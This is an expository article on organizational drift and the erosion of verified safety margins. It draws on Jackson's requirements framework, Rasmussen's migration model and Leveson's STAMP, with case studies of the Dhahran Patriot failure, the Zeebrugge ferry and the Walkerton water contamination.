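# Organizational drift and the loss of verified safety margins

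## What a safety verification shows and how it can stop holding

Organizational drift is the gradual loss of a system's safety margin through many small changes in how people operate, maintain, staff and supervise it. Nobody intends these changes to make the system unsafe, and most of them look sensible at the time. The idea comes from the study of accidents in industry, transport and the armed forces. Investigators repeatedly found cases in which engineers had correctly shown a system to be safe, but a disaster later occurred while much or all of its equipment was working.

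The chemical plant at Bhopal in India is a well-known example. In the years before the gas leak of December 1984 its owners, under pressure to cut costs, did away with refrigeration, put off maintenance, reduced the workforce and changed the rules for replacing workers on a shift. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that a series of decisions, rather than any single one, lowered the plant's margin of safety until almost any slight error could lead to a major accident.

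A safety verification, whether a mathematical proof, a series of tests or an engineering review, supports a claim about a system in particular surroundings. If those surroundings change, the claim may no longer hold, even if the system stays the same.

### What the proof covers

The clearest way of writing this down comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a program is for. In the 1990s the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, describes something the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification, S, describes how the machine will behave at the points where it touches the world, such as its sensors and switches. The remaining statements, W, describe how the world itself behaves. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the letter E for these and other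 authors use D, but the relation is the same:

S, W ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and W alone. Where R is a safety requirement, the statements in W about users, environment and institutions are the operating assumptions, which must be true for the verification to apply.

Jackson's example is an elevator. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the program can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The proof that the program works therefore depends on two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the program cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If the building's owner later replaces the winding gear and the car coasts 10 inches, it will stop 1.75 inches above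 the floor and passengers may trip. The program still works as it did before, and rechecking the proof will reveal no mistake, because the proof takes the 8-inch coast as given.

The proof remains valid when W becomes false because its validity depends on how the statements relate, not on whether W is true. *Reasoning about Inconsistency in RE* (Zamansky, Hadar and Berry, 2016) classes the truth of W as an empirical question, which only observation can settle. R may still be true after W becomes false, through luck or because of some other safeguard, but the operator has lost the reason for believing it. Repeating the verification will not reveal this loss, since the same S and the same written W will yield the same R every time.

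Some specifications rely on W more than others do. Zamansky and colleagues describe a program that calculates a student's average grade by dividing the total by the number of courses, which works as long as every student takes at least one course. A second version reports "not defined" for a student with no courses, so it works whether or not that assumption is true. Designers can sometimes remove the need for an assumption with little effort, but only if they have noticed it.

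Some parts of W are also much more stable than others. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, separates natural laws, which always hold, from assumptions, which tend to be more volatile. He calls some of these assumptions "expectations". They prescribe how people or other parts of the world will behave, although the machine cannot make them do so. For example, a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. Jackson adds that a new system may change human habits and skills in ways that are very hard to predict. W therefore has to describe the world as it will be once people are used to the machine, and if the engineer predicts this wrongly, part of W will eventually prove false.

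An assumption can be wrong in the original analysis. Van Lamsweerde suspects that one such assumption was behind the accident to an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. The assumption was that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, but on a film of water they may not turn. Drift, by contrast, concerns assumptions that were true when the engineers relied on them.

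### Why a valve cannot be safe by itself

Leveson reaches a similar conclusion from physical engineering. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve in a chemical plant, meaning the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. But Leveson holds that a statement about the valve's safety is meaningless without information about the plant around it. Whether the valve contributes to an accident depends on what it connects, what else is happening when it opens, and who responds. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of the parts.

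Reliability, like safety, depends on surroundings, as the phrase "under given conditions" implies. But a manufacturer can list those conditions for the valve alone, such as a range of pressures and temperatures, and test it on a bench. No bench test will reproduce the rest of the plant. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes have not failed, since they met their requirements, but safety on that occasion required more than they could do.

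An accident at a chemical reactor in England shows that a system can be unsafe even when every component, including the software, meets its specification. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. A signal of low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had been added to the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

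A buyer can move a reliable valve to another plant and expect the same reliability under the same conditions, but a verdict of safety does not transfer in this way. It also does not automatically hold for the same plant ten years later, with half the maintenance staff and a different product in the pipes.

### Operating point, boundary and margin

Most systems go from safe to unsafe gradually, which is why engineers speak of margins. The safety boundary is the limit beyond which people cannot continue the work without a serious risk of losing control. The operating point is where actual practice stands at a given time, not where the manual puts it. The safety margin is the distance between the two.

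Leveson notes that one way for air traffic control to get more aircraft through the same airspace is to fly them closer together. This reduces the margin because practice moves toward a safety boundary that has not changed. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called such movement migration and attributed it to the pressure to save cost and effort.

The margin can also shrink while controllers keep the same spacing. If an airport begins to receive heavier aircraft, which leave stronger turbulence behind them, the minimum safe gap grows, and spacing that was once ample may become too short. This is one form of what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the controls that keep it safe do not.

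People can also lose track of where the safety boundary is. For example, the controllers who knew why a rule required a certain spacing may retire, leaving their successors with a number that looks generous. The margin may be unchanged when the last of those controllers leaves, but nobody remaining can tell a harmless reduction from a dangerous one or will notice if the boundary itself shifts.

Physical wear is a different problem from drift, although it can lead to the same accident. A corroded valve no longer meets its specification, so S is no longer true of the machine, and an inspector can discover this by taking the valve apart. With drift, the inspector may find nothing wrong with the valve.

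A change in the data that reaches a machine-learning model is harder to separate from organizational drift. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, observes that such a model usually has no specification that defines correct behavior. Developers instead measure its performance on test data and rely on live inputs being similar. In his illustrative story of a transcription start-up, customers' recordings turn out noisier than those in the academic benchmarks. This is also a failure of W, but it concerns the inputs, and a developer can look for it by comparing the two sets of recordings. Organizational drift can happen even when the inputs stay the same, as when a hospital gives its model the same kind of scan for years while the radiologists gradually stop checking the answers. Data changes and organizational drift can also cause each other, since new users tend to bring new inputs.

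### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Few workplaces have a scale that shows both an operating point and a boundary, but a failure in the Gulf War comes close to providing one. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The General Accounting Office, the auditing agency of the US Congress, investigated at the request of a House subcommittee. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), remains the main account.

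The Patriot was originally designed to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Crews were meant to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries generally stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

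The length of the run mattered because of how the computer kept time. It counted tenths of a second from start-up and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer's 24-bit registers held a truncated value. The computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that this value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the timing error was 0.3433 seconds.

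The system tracked a missile by predicting where it would appear next and processing only the radar echoes from a window around that position, called the range gate. A timing error shifts the range gate by roughly the error multiplied by the target's speed. The first three columns below are GAO's figures. The last column is the margin in hours, based on GAO's estimate that tracking fails after about 20 hours.

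| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) | Margin (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | −28 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | −52 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | −80 |

The clock errors agree with Skeel's factor. The distances are slightly less certain. They imply a target moving at about 2,000 meters per second, but GAO's text puts the speed at Mach 5, which it equates with 3,750 miles per hour. At that speed, the distance at 100 hours would be about 575 meters. The Scud was far outside the window at either speed.

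The 20-hour boundary is extrapolated from data that Israeli crews collected with recorders attached to their Patriots. After 8 hours, the window had shifted by 20 percent. Project officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50 percent after about 20 hours. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, reset the clock to zero.

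The Army had the Israeli figures on February 11, two weeks before the attack. Its officials thought the Israelis' use was atypical and assumed that other users did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They wrote a correction and released it on February 16, but they did not use the data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it became useless. According to GAO, a message on February 21 warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on internal Army documents, reports that no alert went to operators. In both accounts, crews were not given a limit in hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

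It is also unclear whether the limit was ever written down. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that GAO reports what the designers expected but does not say that the system's requirements included a maximum running time. If they did not, "a few hours" was an operating assumption that nobody was required to check.

The Army was running the old machine for longer hours, and it had also changed the machine. It modified the software six times during the conflict, and Skeel argues that one of these modifications made the clock error dangerous. Tracking should depend on the time between two radar pulses, and if both pulse times carry the same proportional error, the difference between them is off by only one part in a million. To handle fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they did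 not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole error accumulated since start-up in the result.

Skeel gives "further inquiries" as his source for this but names no document, and GAO describes the loss of precision without mentioning a half-installed routine. His version is still more convincing, because it explains why time since start-up should have affected tracking at all. Ladkin, following a colleague, treats that dependence as a second design fault. US commanders had declined to attach recorders for fear of causing a shutdown, and Army investigators concluded that nobody would ever know the exact cause of the failure, though they thought the software was the most likely one. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even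 when they tracked them.

If Skeel is right, the change of use and the partial software repair each explain about half of the failure. Even with the modified software, a battery that restarted every few hours would have kept its window close to the target. Running for 100 hours would have made almost no difference to tracking if the routine had been used everywhere it was needed, or nowhere. But running time rose from a few hours to more than 100, and the partial repair reduced the safe limit to about 20 hours. Army officials had the data to calculate that limit but did not, and they wrongly presumed that no crew would run a Patriot long enough to reach it.

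## Rasmussen: cost and effort pressures move work toward the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed that the everyday search for cheaper and easier ways of working moves an organization toward its safety boundary. He was interested in workplaces where the job stays roughly the same and nobody orders anything risky. At Dhahran, by contrast, the crew ran its Patriot battery for more than 100 hours because the weapon was being used for a new purpose in the war. Rasmussen began his career designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Accident records led him and his colleagues to study operators' mistakes, then managers' decisions, and finally the laws that are supposed to influence managers.

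### Three boundaries and two gradients

Instructions never fully determine how people do a job. Whoever writes a procedure usually thinks about one task at a time, while the worker has several to do and must decide how and when to do each. Rasmussen claims that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and notes that civil servants strike by working according to the rules. Even in nuclear power plants, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, for reasons that look sensible given the workload and the time available. After an accident, investigators will therefore nearly always find that someone broke a rule, often by doing what everyone there did, so Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews blame human error in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

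Rasmussen calls the range of choices left open to workers the "work space" and draws three boundaries around it. The first is the boundary of economic failure, past which the organization cannot afford to continue. The second is the boundary of unacceptable workload, past which the staff cannot keep up. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or the safety boundary.

Rasmussen describes two pressures inside this space, which he calls gradients. Managers supply a cost gradient by favoring cheaper options, and workers find an effort gradient as they learn less tiring ways to do the job. The cost gradient pushes work away from economic failure and the effort gradient pushes it away from overload. In Rasmussen's diagram, both push it toward the safety boundary. No comparable daily pressure pushes back, because managers see costs every month and workers feel the effort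 on every shift, but a plant may run for decades without the accident that would show either of them where the limit was.

Practice also varies from day to day, as people cope with a late delivery or an absent colleague. Rasmussen compares this to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. Workers discover shortcuts through this variation, and the gradients influence which ones they keep. On some days, it also brings work much closer to the safety boundary than it is on average.

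People usually cannot see the safety boundary, so they rely on where they believe it is. In Rasmussen's diagram, safety campaigns create a counter-gradient that holds work back at a perceived boundary, which lies inside the real one. He labels the gap between them the error margin. Someone who crosses the perceived boundary may notice and come back. Crossing the real boundary may cause an accident if the crossing is irreversible.

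The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) points out that Rasmussen wrote in 1997 about people finding their way around a work space. An organization's operating point is therefore a simplification that combines the practice of many people, some of whom may be working far more cautiously than others. Rasmussen's diagram is nonetheless easy to read as a plot of the whole system's state.

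### Why layers of defense decay unnoticed

Designers of hazardous plants allow for people crossing the safety boundary by using defense in depth, meaning several protections that must all fail before anyone is hurt. A chemical tank might have an operator watching the level, an alarm, an automatic cutoff and a wall to contain a spill. If the operator stops watching, the alarm still sounds and nothing spills. Rasmussen saw it as a basic problem that breaching one defense has no immediate, visible effect. He concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defenses are likely to "degenerate systematically through time."

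Some made-up figures show how little the staff would notice. Suppose each of the tank's four defenses fails independently, once in every 100 times it is needed, and the level rises too high ten times a year. All four will fail together once in 100 million such events. If two have lapsed unnoticed, the other two will fail together once in 10,000 events. Yet the weakened plant still has about a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a spill, so its record will very probably look the same as the intact plant's.

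The arrangement also makes it hard for anyone to know their own limit. A technician can safely put off testing the cutoff for a month if the operator is watching the tank, and the operator can safely look away if the technician has tested it. Each may be unaware of what the other is doing. In Rasmussen's words, the boundary of safe behavior for one person "depends on the possible violation of defences by other actors."

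*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how this might happen with an automated system that keeps an aircraft on course along a runway. To get more aircraft through in clear weather, an operator might let the aircraft stray a little further off course, or wait longer before disengaging the automation. The system would then enter states that its original safety case ruled out. If traffic flows better and nothing goes wrong, nobody treats those states as violations, and each uneventful month makes it harder to see that the risk has risen.

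Rasmussen argued that once many people have weakened the defenses, a normal variation in somebody's behavior can set off a disaster. If a safety measure had prevented that particular trigger, another would very likely have set off the disaster later. He therefore thought that explaining an accident as a chain of events and errors was of little use to people trying to design a better system.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

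Rasmussen's main case study is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. Someone who explained the accident only by the open doors would blame a few crew members.

His diagram spreads the causes across vessel design, harbor design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. In the diagram, equipment added by the shipyard, excess passenger numbers and truck companies' routine excess loads impaired the ship's stability. It also includes the company's transfer of the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais and the crew had to change its docking procedure. The other causes it lists include time pressure, standing orders, the crew's working patterns and what Rasmussen calls "unsafe heuristics," or risky rules of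 thumb.

According to Rasmussen, each of these decision makers was trying to be cost-effective within one department. They were busy with their own work and very likely could not see how their decisions combined, since the danger of an extra load depended on choices that others were making elsewhere. An analyst can easily see the combined effect afterwards.

Outside supervision can decay in the same way. Rasmussen also mapped the conflicts that investigators found after accidents to supertankers and roll-on/roll-off vehicle ferries. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralized the insurers and national authorities that should have restrained shipowners. Owners influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships, and the two together failed to inform legislators adequately. These bodies are supposed to notice when a company's own defenses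 have weakened, but they were under commercial pressure too.

Zeebrugge is a good example of separate decisions combining into a danger that no single department could see. It is weaker evidence of migration, because the diagram has no dates and does not show the company's practice moving closer to the safety boundary over time. Transferring the ship was also a single decision, whereas at Bhopal many small cost cuts accumulated.

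Rasmussen cites court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough (a British chemical plant that exploded in 1974) and Chernobyl as evidence of a systematic migration toward accident, under pressure to cut costs "in an aggressive, competitive environment." Chernobyl does not fit that description well because it was a Soviet state power station. Production targets may have had a similar effect there, but the theory would then have to cover more than market competition. Researchers also dispute whether migration is as general as he believed, and later work on this question tested his framework on the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario.

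### An invented plant, month by month

Rasmussen gave no equations for migration, but a simple calculation shows why the danger can appear so late. All the numbers here are invented. A plant starts with an average safety margin of 100 units and loses 1 unit a month. Its practice varies around the average along a normal, or bell-shaped, curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, and each month's variation is independent of the last. The plant crosses the safety boundary in any month when its actual margin falls below zero. The chance of this in month *t* is

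P(t) = Φ(−(100 − t) / 10)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations from the average. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a safety campaign stops the decline for a year, from month 60 to month 72, after which the old rate of loss resumes.

| Month | Average margin | Chance of crossing that month | Average margin with campaign | Chance of crossing with campaign |
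|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1 in 30,000 | 40 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 70 | 30 | 1 in 740 | 40 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 1 in 44 | 32 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 in 6 | 22 | 1 in 72 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 12 | 1 in 9 |

Between months 60 and 70 the plant loses margin no faster than before, but the monthly risk rises more than fortyfold. The staff are unlikely to learn this from experience, because the chance of reaching month 70 without a crossing is over 99 percent, and even at month 80 it is about 91 percent. A manager who judged safety by the accident record would probably see nearly seven years without an accident, even though the risk was becoming serious by the end of that period.

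The campaign delays every later increase in risk by exactly twelve months, but it recovers none of the margin the plant had already lost. The plant reaches a risk of 1 in 740 at month 82 instead of month 70, and 1 in 44 at month 92 instead of month 80.

The starting date therefore matters. If managers wait until month 80 and then stop the decline for a year, they hold the monthly risk at 1 in 44. The chance of at least one crossing during that year is still about 24 percent, compared with about 73 percent without the campaign. The campaign is well worthwhile, but the plant also needs to regain some of its margin.

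Reducing the variation also helps. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the plant would reach a monthly risk of 1 in 30,000 at month 80, twenty months later than before, though the average margin would still run out at month 100.

The exact odds depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. If extreme months were more common than the curve implies, the risk would appear earlier and rise more gradually. The calculation also leaves out any reaction by the staff, who may be frightened by a near miss or gain confidence from it.

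### Going solid

Rasmussen and Richard Cook, an anesthesiologist at the University of Chicago, applied the three-boundary model to hospitals in *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005). They added a marginal boundary, a line that an organization draws inside the safety boundary because it does not know exactly where the real limit is. When the operating point crosses the marginal boundary and no accident follows, people recognize a near miss and usually pull back. But they may also decide that the new position was acceptable and redraw the line closer to the real limit.

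Cook and Rasmussen call a system stable when its operating point makes only small, random movements. A stable system can still have a small safety margin. A hospital, for example, may work very close to the safety boundary for years and stay inside it because its practice hardly varies.

The loss of slack can upset this. Cook and Rasmussen observe that most healthcare used to be loosely coupled, meaning that events in one part of a hospital had only a limited effect elsewhere. Spare capacity absorbed short surges in demand, but modern management has since removed much of it as inefficient. "Going solid" is nuclear power slang for what happens when liquid completely fills a vessel that normally also holds some steam. Steam cushions changes in pressure because it compresses easily. Liquid barely compresses, so once the steam is gone, a small disturbance can make the pressure jump.

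A hospital with no free beds behaves similarly. If intensive care is full, patients who need it after surgery have to stay in the recovery room. When the recovery room fills up, surgeons cannot start the next operation because the patient would have nowhere to go afterwards. A delayed discharge on one ward can then hold up an operating room on another floor, which a few empty beds would have prevented.

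In the invented plant, going solid would increase the standard deviation of practice. At month 60, the average margin is 40 units and the monthly risk is 1 in 30,000. If the standard deviation doubled to 20 units, the risk would immediately rise to 1 in 44, even though the average margin had not changed. An organization can therefore become much more dangerous through a measure that seems unrelated to safety, such as closing beds that are usually empty.

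### Simulating the pressures

Morrison and Wears (2021) turned the theory into a computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*. They used system dynamics, which tracks how quantities affect one another over time through feedback loops. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe the model in detail and extend it to shipping companies in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*.

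Morrison and Wears put the operating point on a single vertical scale, where higher is safer. They merged Rasmussen's workload and economic boundaries into one efficiency boundary. Safety pressure pushes the operating point up and efficiency pressure pushes it down. A temporary departure from normal practice, called an excursion, is a near miss if it passes the marginal boundary and an accident if it passes the safety boundary.

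Some of the loops in the model resist change. When the operating point sinks toward the marginal boundary, safety pressure grows and pushes it back up. When it rises, efficiency pressure grows and pushes it back down. If both boundaries stayed fixed, the operating point would tend to settle between them.

Both boundaries can move, however, which creates reinforcing feedback loops. After an excursion past the marginal boundary causes no accident, the organization lowers that boundary. The operating point is then further from the boundary, so safety pressure weakens and the operating point moves down again. The efficiency boundary also moves down, because a company that has operated more cheaply without an accident comes to expect that efficiency, and the pressure to economize increases.

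Morrison and Wears report that their simulations reproduced the behavior Rasmussen had described in a variety of scenarios, including organizations "flirting with the margin" at very high risk of catastrophe. Since they built the model from his description, this agreement is evidence that the theory is coherent, but it cannot show that real organizations work this way. The pair of reinforcing loops is probably the most useful part of the model. Each success changes what the organization expects of itself, so drift can continue even if outside competition does not increase.

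Nizar and colleagues restored workload as a separate influence. In their model, pressure for efficiency gives seafarers more work, and the crew respond with shortcuts that managers on shore may never hear about. They simulated a company whose managers see only some of these shortcuts and one whose managers see all of them, running each version 100 times. Over ten simulated years, the partly informed company averaged 8.56 accidents and the fully informed one averaged 4.99. Full information reduced accidents by 35 to 42 percent across all the run lengths they tried.

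The accident rate also rose with the length of the run. The partly informed company averaged 0.40 accidents in a one-year run, 0.78 a year over four years, and 0.87 a year over fifteen. This pattern would fit a company that used up most of its initial margin early and then stayed near the boundary. The numbers don't describe a real fleet, because Nizar and colleagues chose the variables on theoretical grounds and gave them no physical units. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and the comparison shows how much can depend, within his theory, on whether managers know what their staff are doing.

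### What Rasmussen recommended

Rasmussen expected that if a shrinking safety margin were widened, people would use up most of the addition. His evidence came mainly from road traffic. He cites a German comparison of accidents among taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, and a Danish report on new bicycle paths in Copenhagen, as cases where people had adapted in ways that offset a safety measure. The psychologist Gerald Wilde called this tendency risk homeostasis and theorized that people adjust their behavior to keep the risk they perceive at a stable level. Rasmussen instead thought that drivers respond to how the car handles and drive close to the point where they would lose control, without weighing anything as abstract as risk.

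If Rasmussen was right, the way a system behaves near its limit matters more than how far away the limit is. Suppose a new braking system lets drivers corner faster but gives less warning before a skid. Once drivers adapt, they will be as close to losing control as before, with less time to recover. Rasmussen warned that such an "improvement" can leave people worse off.

Managers of a chemical plant don't get the constant feedback from a storage tank that drivers get from the road. If managers use up an added margin, they are more likely to do it through budgets and production targets than through the feel of the controls. Compensation may also be partial, leaving some of the benefit. The traffic studies give reason not to assume that added margin will last, but they are far from showing that it always disappears.

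Rasmussen saw some value in safety campaigns because they counter the pressure to save money, but he objected that the pressure continues after a campaign stops. He wrote that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end," because a campaign works only while it offsets the demands of the work. He also thought this approach had already achieved most of what it could in industries with good safety records, and that further improvement would probably have to come from changing the particular conditions that shaped people's behavior.

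Rasmussen considered it most promising to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to workers, and let workers practice handling situations near them. He expected this to help production too. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a very large margin that people will erode in unpredictable ways. The Patriot crews lacked a visible boundary because they were never given a limit in hours.

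The method for finding the safety boundary depends on the hazard. Ordinary workplace injuries are common enough for a company to count them and see whether its precautions are working. Train collisions and hotel fires are rarer, and safety has improved mainly through study of the latest disaster. Nuclear plant designers cannot wait for disasters to learn from, so they calculate the risk in advance from a model of how an accident would unfold.

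Rasmussen wanted plants of this last kind to keep using the calculation after they opened. Its preconditions would become specifications for running the plant, and the staff would update the analysis with data on how people actually operated and maintained the equipment. Someone would then have to check the operating assumptions behind a safety verification. He admitted that for less structured work, finding the boundaries was "still a research issue." In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, Krasnovsky (2026) tries to make drift observable in software operations.

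In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) describe the general method as closed-loop control. An organization sets an explicit safety target, observes its actual level of safety, and acts to reduce the difference. They regard people as an important safety resource because a person can respond to a situation that no procedure covers.

Rasmussen's analysis of layered defenses shows how demanding it would be to display a worker's safety boundary. The technician who wants to put off testing the tank's cutoff needs to know the cutoff's test interval, whether the operator is watching the level, whether the alarm works, and whether anyone has cut a drain through the containment wall. A display of her safety boundary would have to change whenever a colleague affected one of these other defenses.

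## Leveson: parts of a system change and its safety controls do not

Nancy Leveson accepted Rasmussen's account of why work moves toward the safety boundary. She also adopted his idea that safety is a matter of control, and extended it to the people who design a system as well as those who run it. This drew her attention to a danger that can arise without pressure to save money. Engineers, managers or legislators may change one part of a system for good reasons but leave its safety controls unchanged.

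### Safety as a control problem

Leveson named her accident model STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a condition on behavior that must hold to avoid an accident. In the English chemical reactor that overheated, the constraint was that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to enter. The computer therefore always had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but the programmers' instructions did not include that rule.

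The control structure consists of the people, organizations, rules and devices that enforce such constraints, together with the feedback they receive. A controller may be a person, an organization or a program. Leveson takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby four things a controller must have to control anything: a goal, such as keeping the pressure below a limit; a way to act on the process; a model of the current state of the process, called the process model; and feedback to keep that model up to date. A thermostat's process model may have only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large one.

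Feedback can be misleading even when it arrives. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators sent a command to a valve and saw an indication that it had moved. The indicator was wired to detect only that power had reached the valve, which had not moved. The operators had a goal and a means of acting, but their process model was wrong.

Controllers work at several levels, from legislatures through regulators and company managers down to operators. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs reports on whether those constraints are working. Rasmussen and Svedung drew one such hierarchy, mainly for operations. Leveson draws two, one for developing a system and one for operating it, because different people are often in charge of each. In the US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, one group certifies types of aircraft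 and another supervises the airlines.

The two hierarchies have to exchange information. A manufacturer must tell its customers which operating assumptions its safety analysis relied on, and the customers must report how the system performs in use. Without those reports, the manufacturer may keep using an analysis based on conditions that no longer exist.

### Outdated rules and outdated models

Leveson calls such mismatches asynchronous evolution, a term she took from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, who used it in a 1987 study of occupational accidents. Engineers may have carefully redesigned the part that changed, or it may have deteriorated. Either way, people and devices elsewhere in the system still operate as if it had not changed.

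Leveson's classification of control flaws lists asynchronous evolution twice. In both entries the process changes, but in one the rule for controlling it stays the same, and in the other nobody updates the controller's process model. An outdated rule needs to be replaced even if the controller has perfect information, whereas an outdated process model calls for better feedback, because the controller may be applying a good rule to conditions that no longer exist.

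Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996, had both problems. It reused inertial reference software, which tracks a rocket's motion, from Ariane 4. The new rocket followed a different trajectory, but the software had not changed to suit it. The inertial system sent an error message, which the software controlling the rocket's attitude, or orientation, interpreted as flight data. The attitude software then used the wrong orientation and issued an unsafe command. Leveson points out that the components operated exactly as their designers had planned.

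In 1998 ground controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun. One factor was that someone had changed the function of a procedure for spinning down the gyroscopes, and nobody had told the operators. Leveson mentions this case under outdated control rules, but it seems to fit the other entry better, since the operators' understanding of the procedure was out of date.

The users of implanted pacemakers changed. The original hazard analysis assumed patients would be adults and would lie quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children. Even if no child came to harm, the analysis no longer covered everyone who had the device, and somebody needed to check whether the controls were still adequate.

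### The Walkerton water supply

These three cases each involve one change and one control that should have changed with it. The water contamination in Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people, involved many more of each. In May 2000, bacteria, mainly a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, entered the water supply. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) gave the official account, and *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, 2003) used the accident as a full case study of STAMP.

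Between May 8 and May 12, 134 millimeters of rain fell on Walkerton and helped carry bacteria from manure on a nearby farm into Well 5, a shallow well in fractured bedrock. The town's Public Utilities Commission was supposed to add enough chlorine that 0.5 milligrams per liter remained after 15 minutes, and to measure this residual every day. A missing residual can mean that contamination has used up the chlorine. The operators routinely added too little chlorine. For more than 20 years they had also skipped the measurement on most days and entered made-up figures in the log. The foreman, Frank Koebel, took no reading at Well 5 on May 13. O'Connor concluded that a reading would almost certainly have shown no chlorine.

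On May 17 a private laboratory told Koebel's brother Stan, the general manager, that samples of the town's water contained *E. coli*. The laboratory did not tell the Ministry of the Environment. When health officials called two days later, Stan Koebel assured them that the water was "okay." He had been running another well without chlorination and did not want them to find out. The local health unit advised residents to boil their water on May 21, but did not learn of the laboratory results until May 23.

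On paper, the residents had several protections against bad operators. Elected commissioners supervised the utility. The Ministry of the Environment approved new wells, inspected waterworks, certified operators and ran a program that monitored drinking water across the province. Government laboratories tested the town's samples and sent bad results to both the operators and the authorities. The health unit could then warn the public.

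In the years before the outbreak, the province and the town changed many of these arrangements. The budget and staff figures below, and the dates for the monitoring program, come from Leveson and colleagues.

| When | What changed | What did not change with it |
|---|---|---|
| By 1992 | The ministry commonly attached treatment and monitoring conditions to approvals of new waterworks | Well 5 kept its 1979 approval, which had no conditions |
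| 1993 | Ontario made certification compulsory for water operators | The Koebel brothers received certificates for their experience, without a course or examination |
| 1994 | Provincial guidelines called for continuous monitoring at wells under the direct influence of surface water | The ministry did not review existing wells, and Well 5 got no continuous monitors |
| 1996 | Government laboratories stopped testing water for towns, and private laboratories took over | The instruction to report bad results to the authorities remained a guideline, with no legal force |
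| 1996–97 | The province dropped *E. coli* testing from its monitoring program, then closed the program | The ministry was still responsible for overseeing water quality |
| Second half of the 1990s | The province cut the ministry's budget by 42 percent and laid off 900 of its 2,400 monitoring and enforcement staff | The ministry's legal duties stayed the same |
| May 2000 | Walkerton switched to a laboratory that treated test results as confidential to the client | Nobody told the new laboratory about the reporting guideline |

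The first three changes were improvements and did not make Well 5 more dangerous, but the ministry now knew what such a well needed and did not apply that knowledge to Well 5. O'Connor found that continuous monitors would have prevented the outbreak. He blamed the ministry for their absence because the operators lacked the training to recognize that Well 5 needed them.

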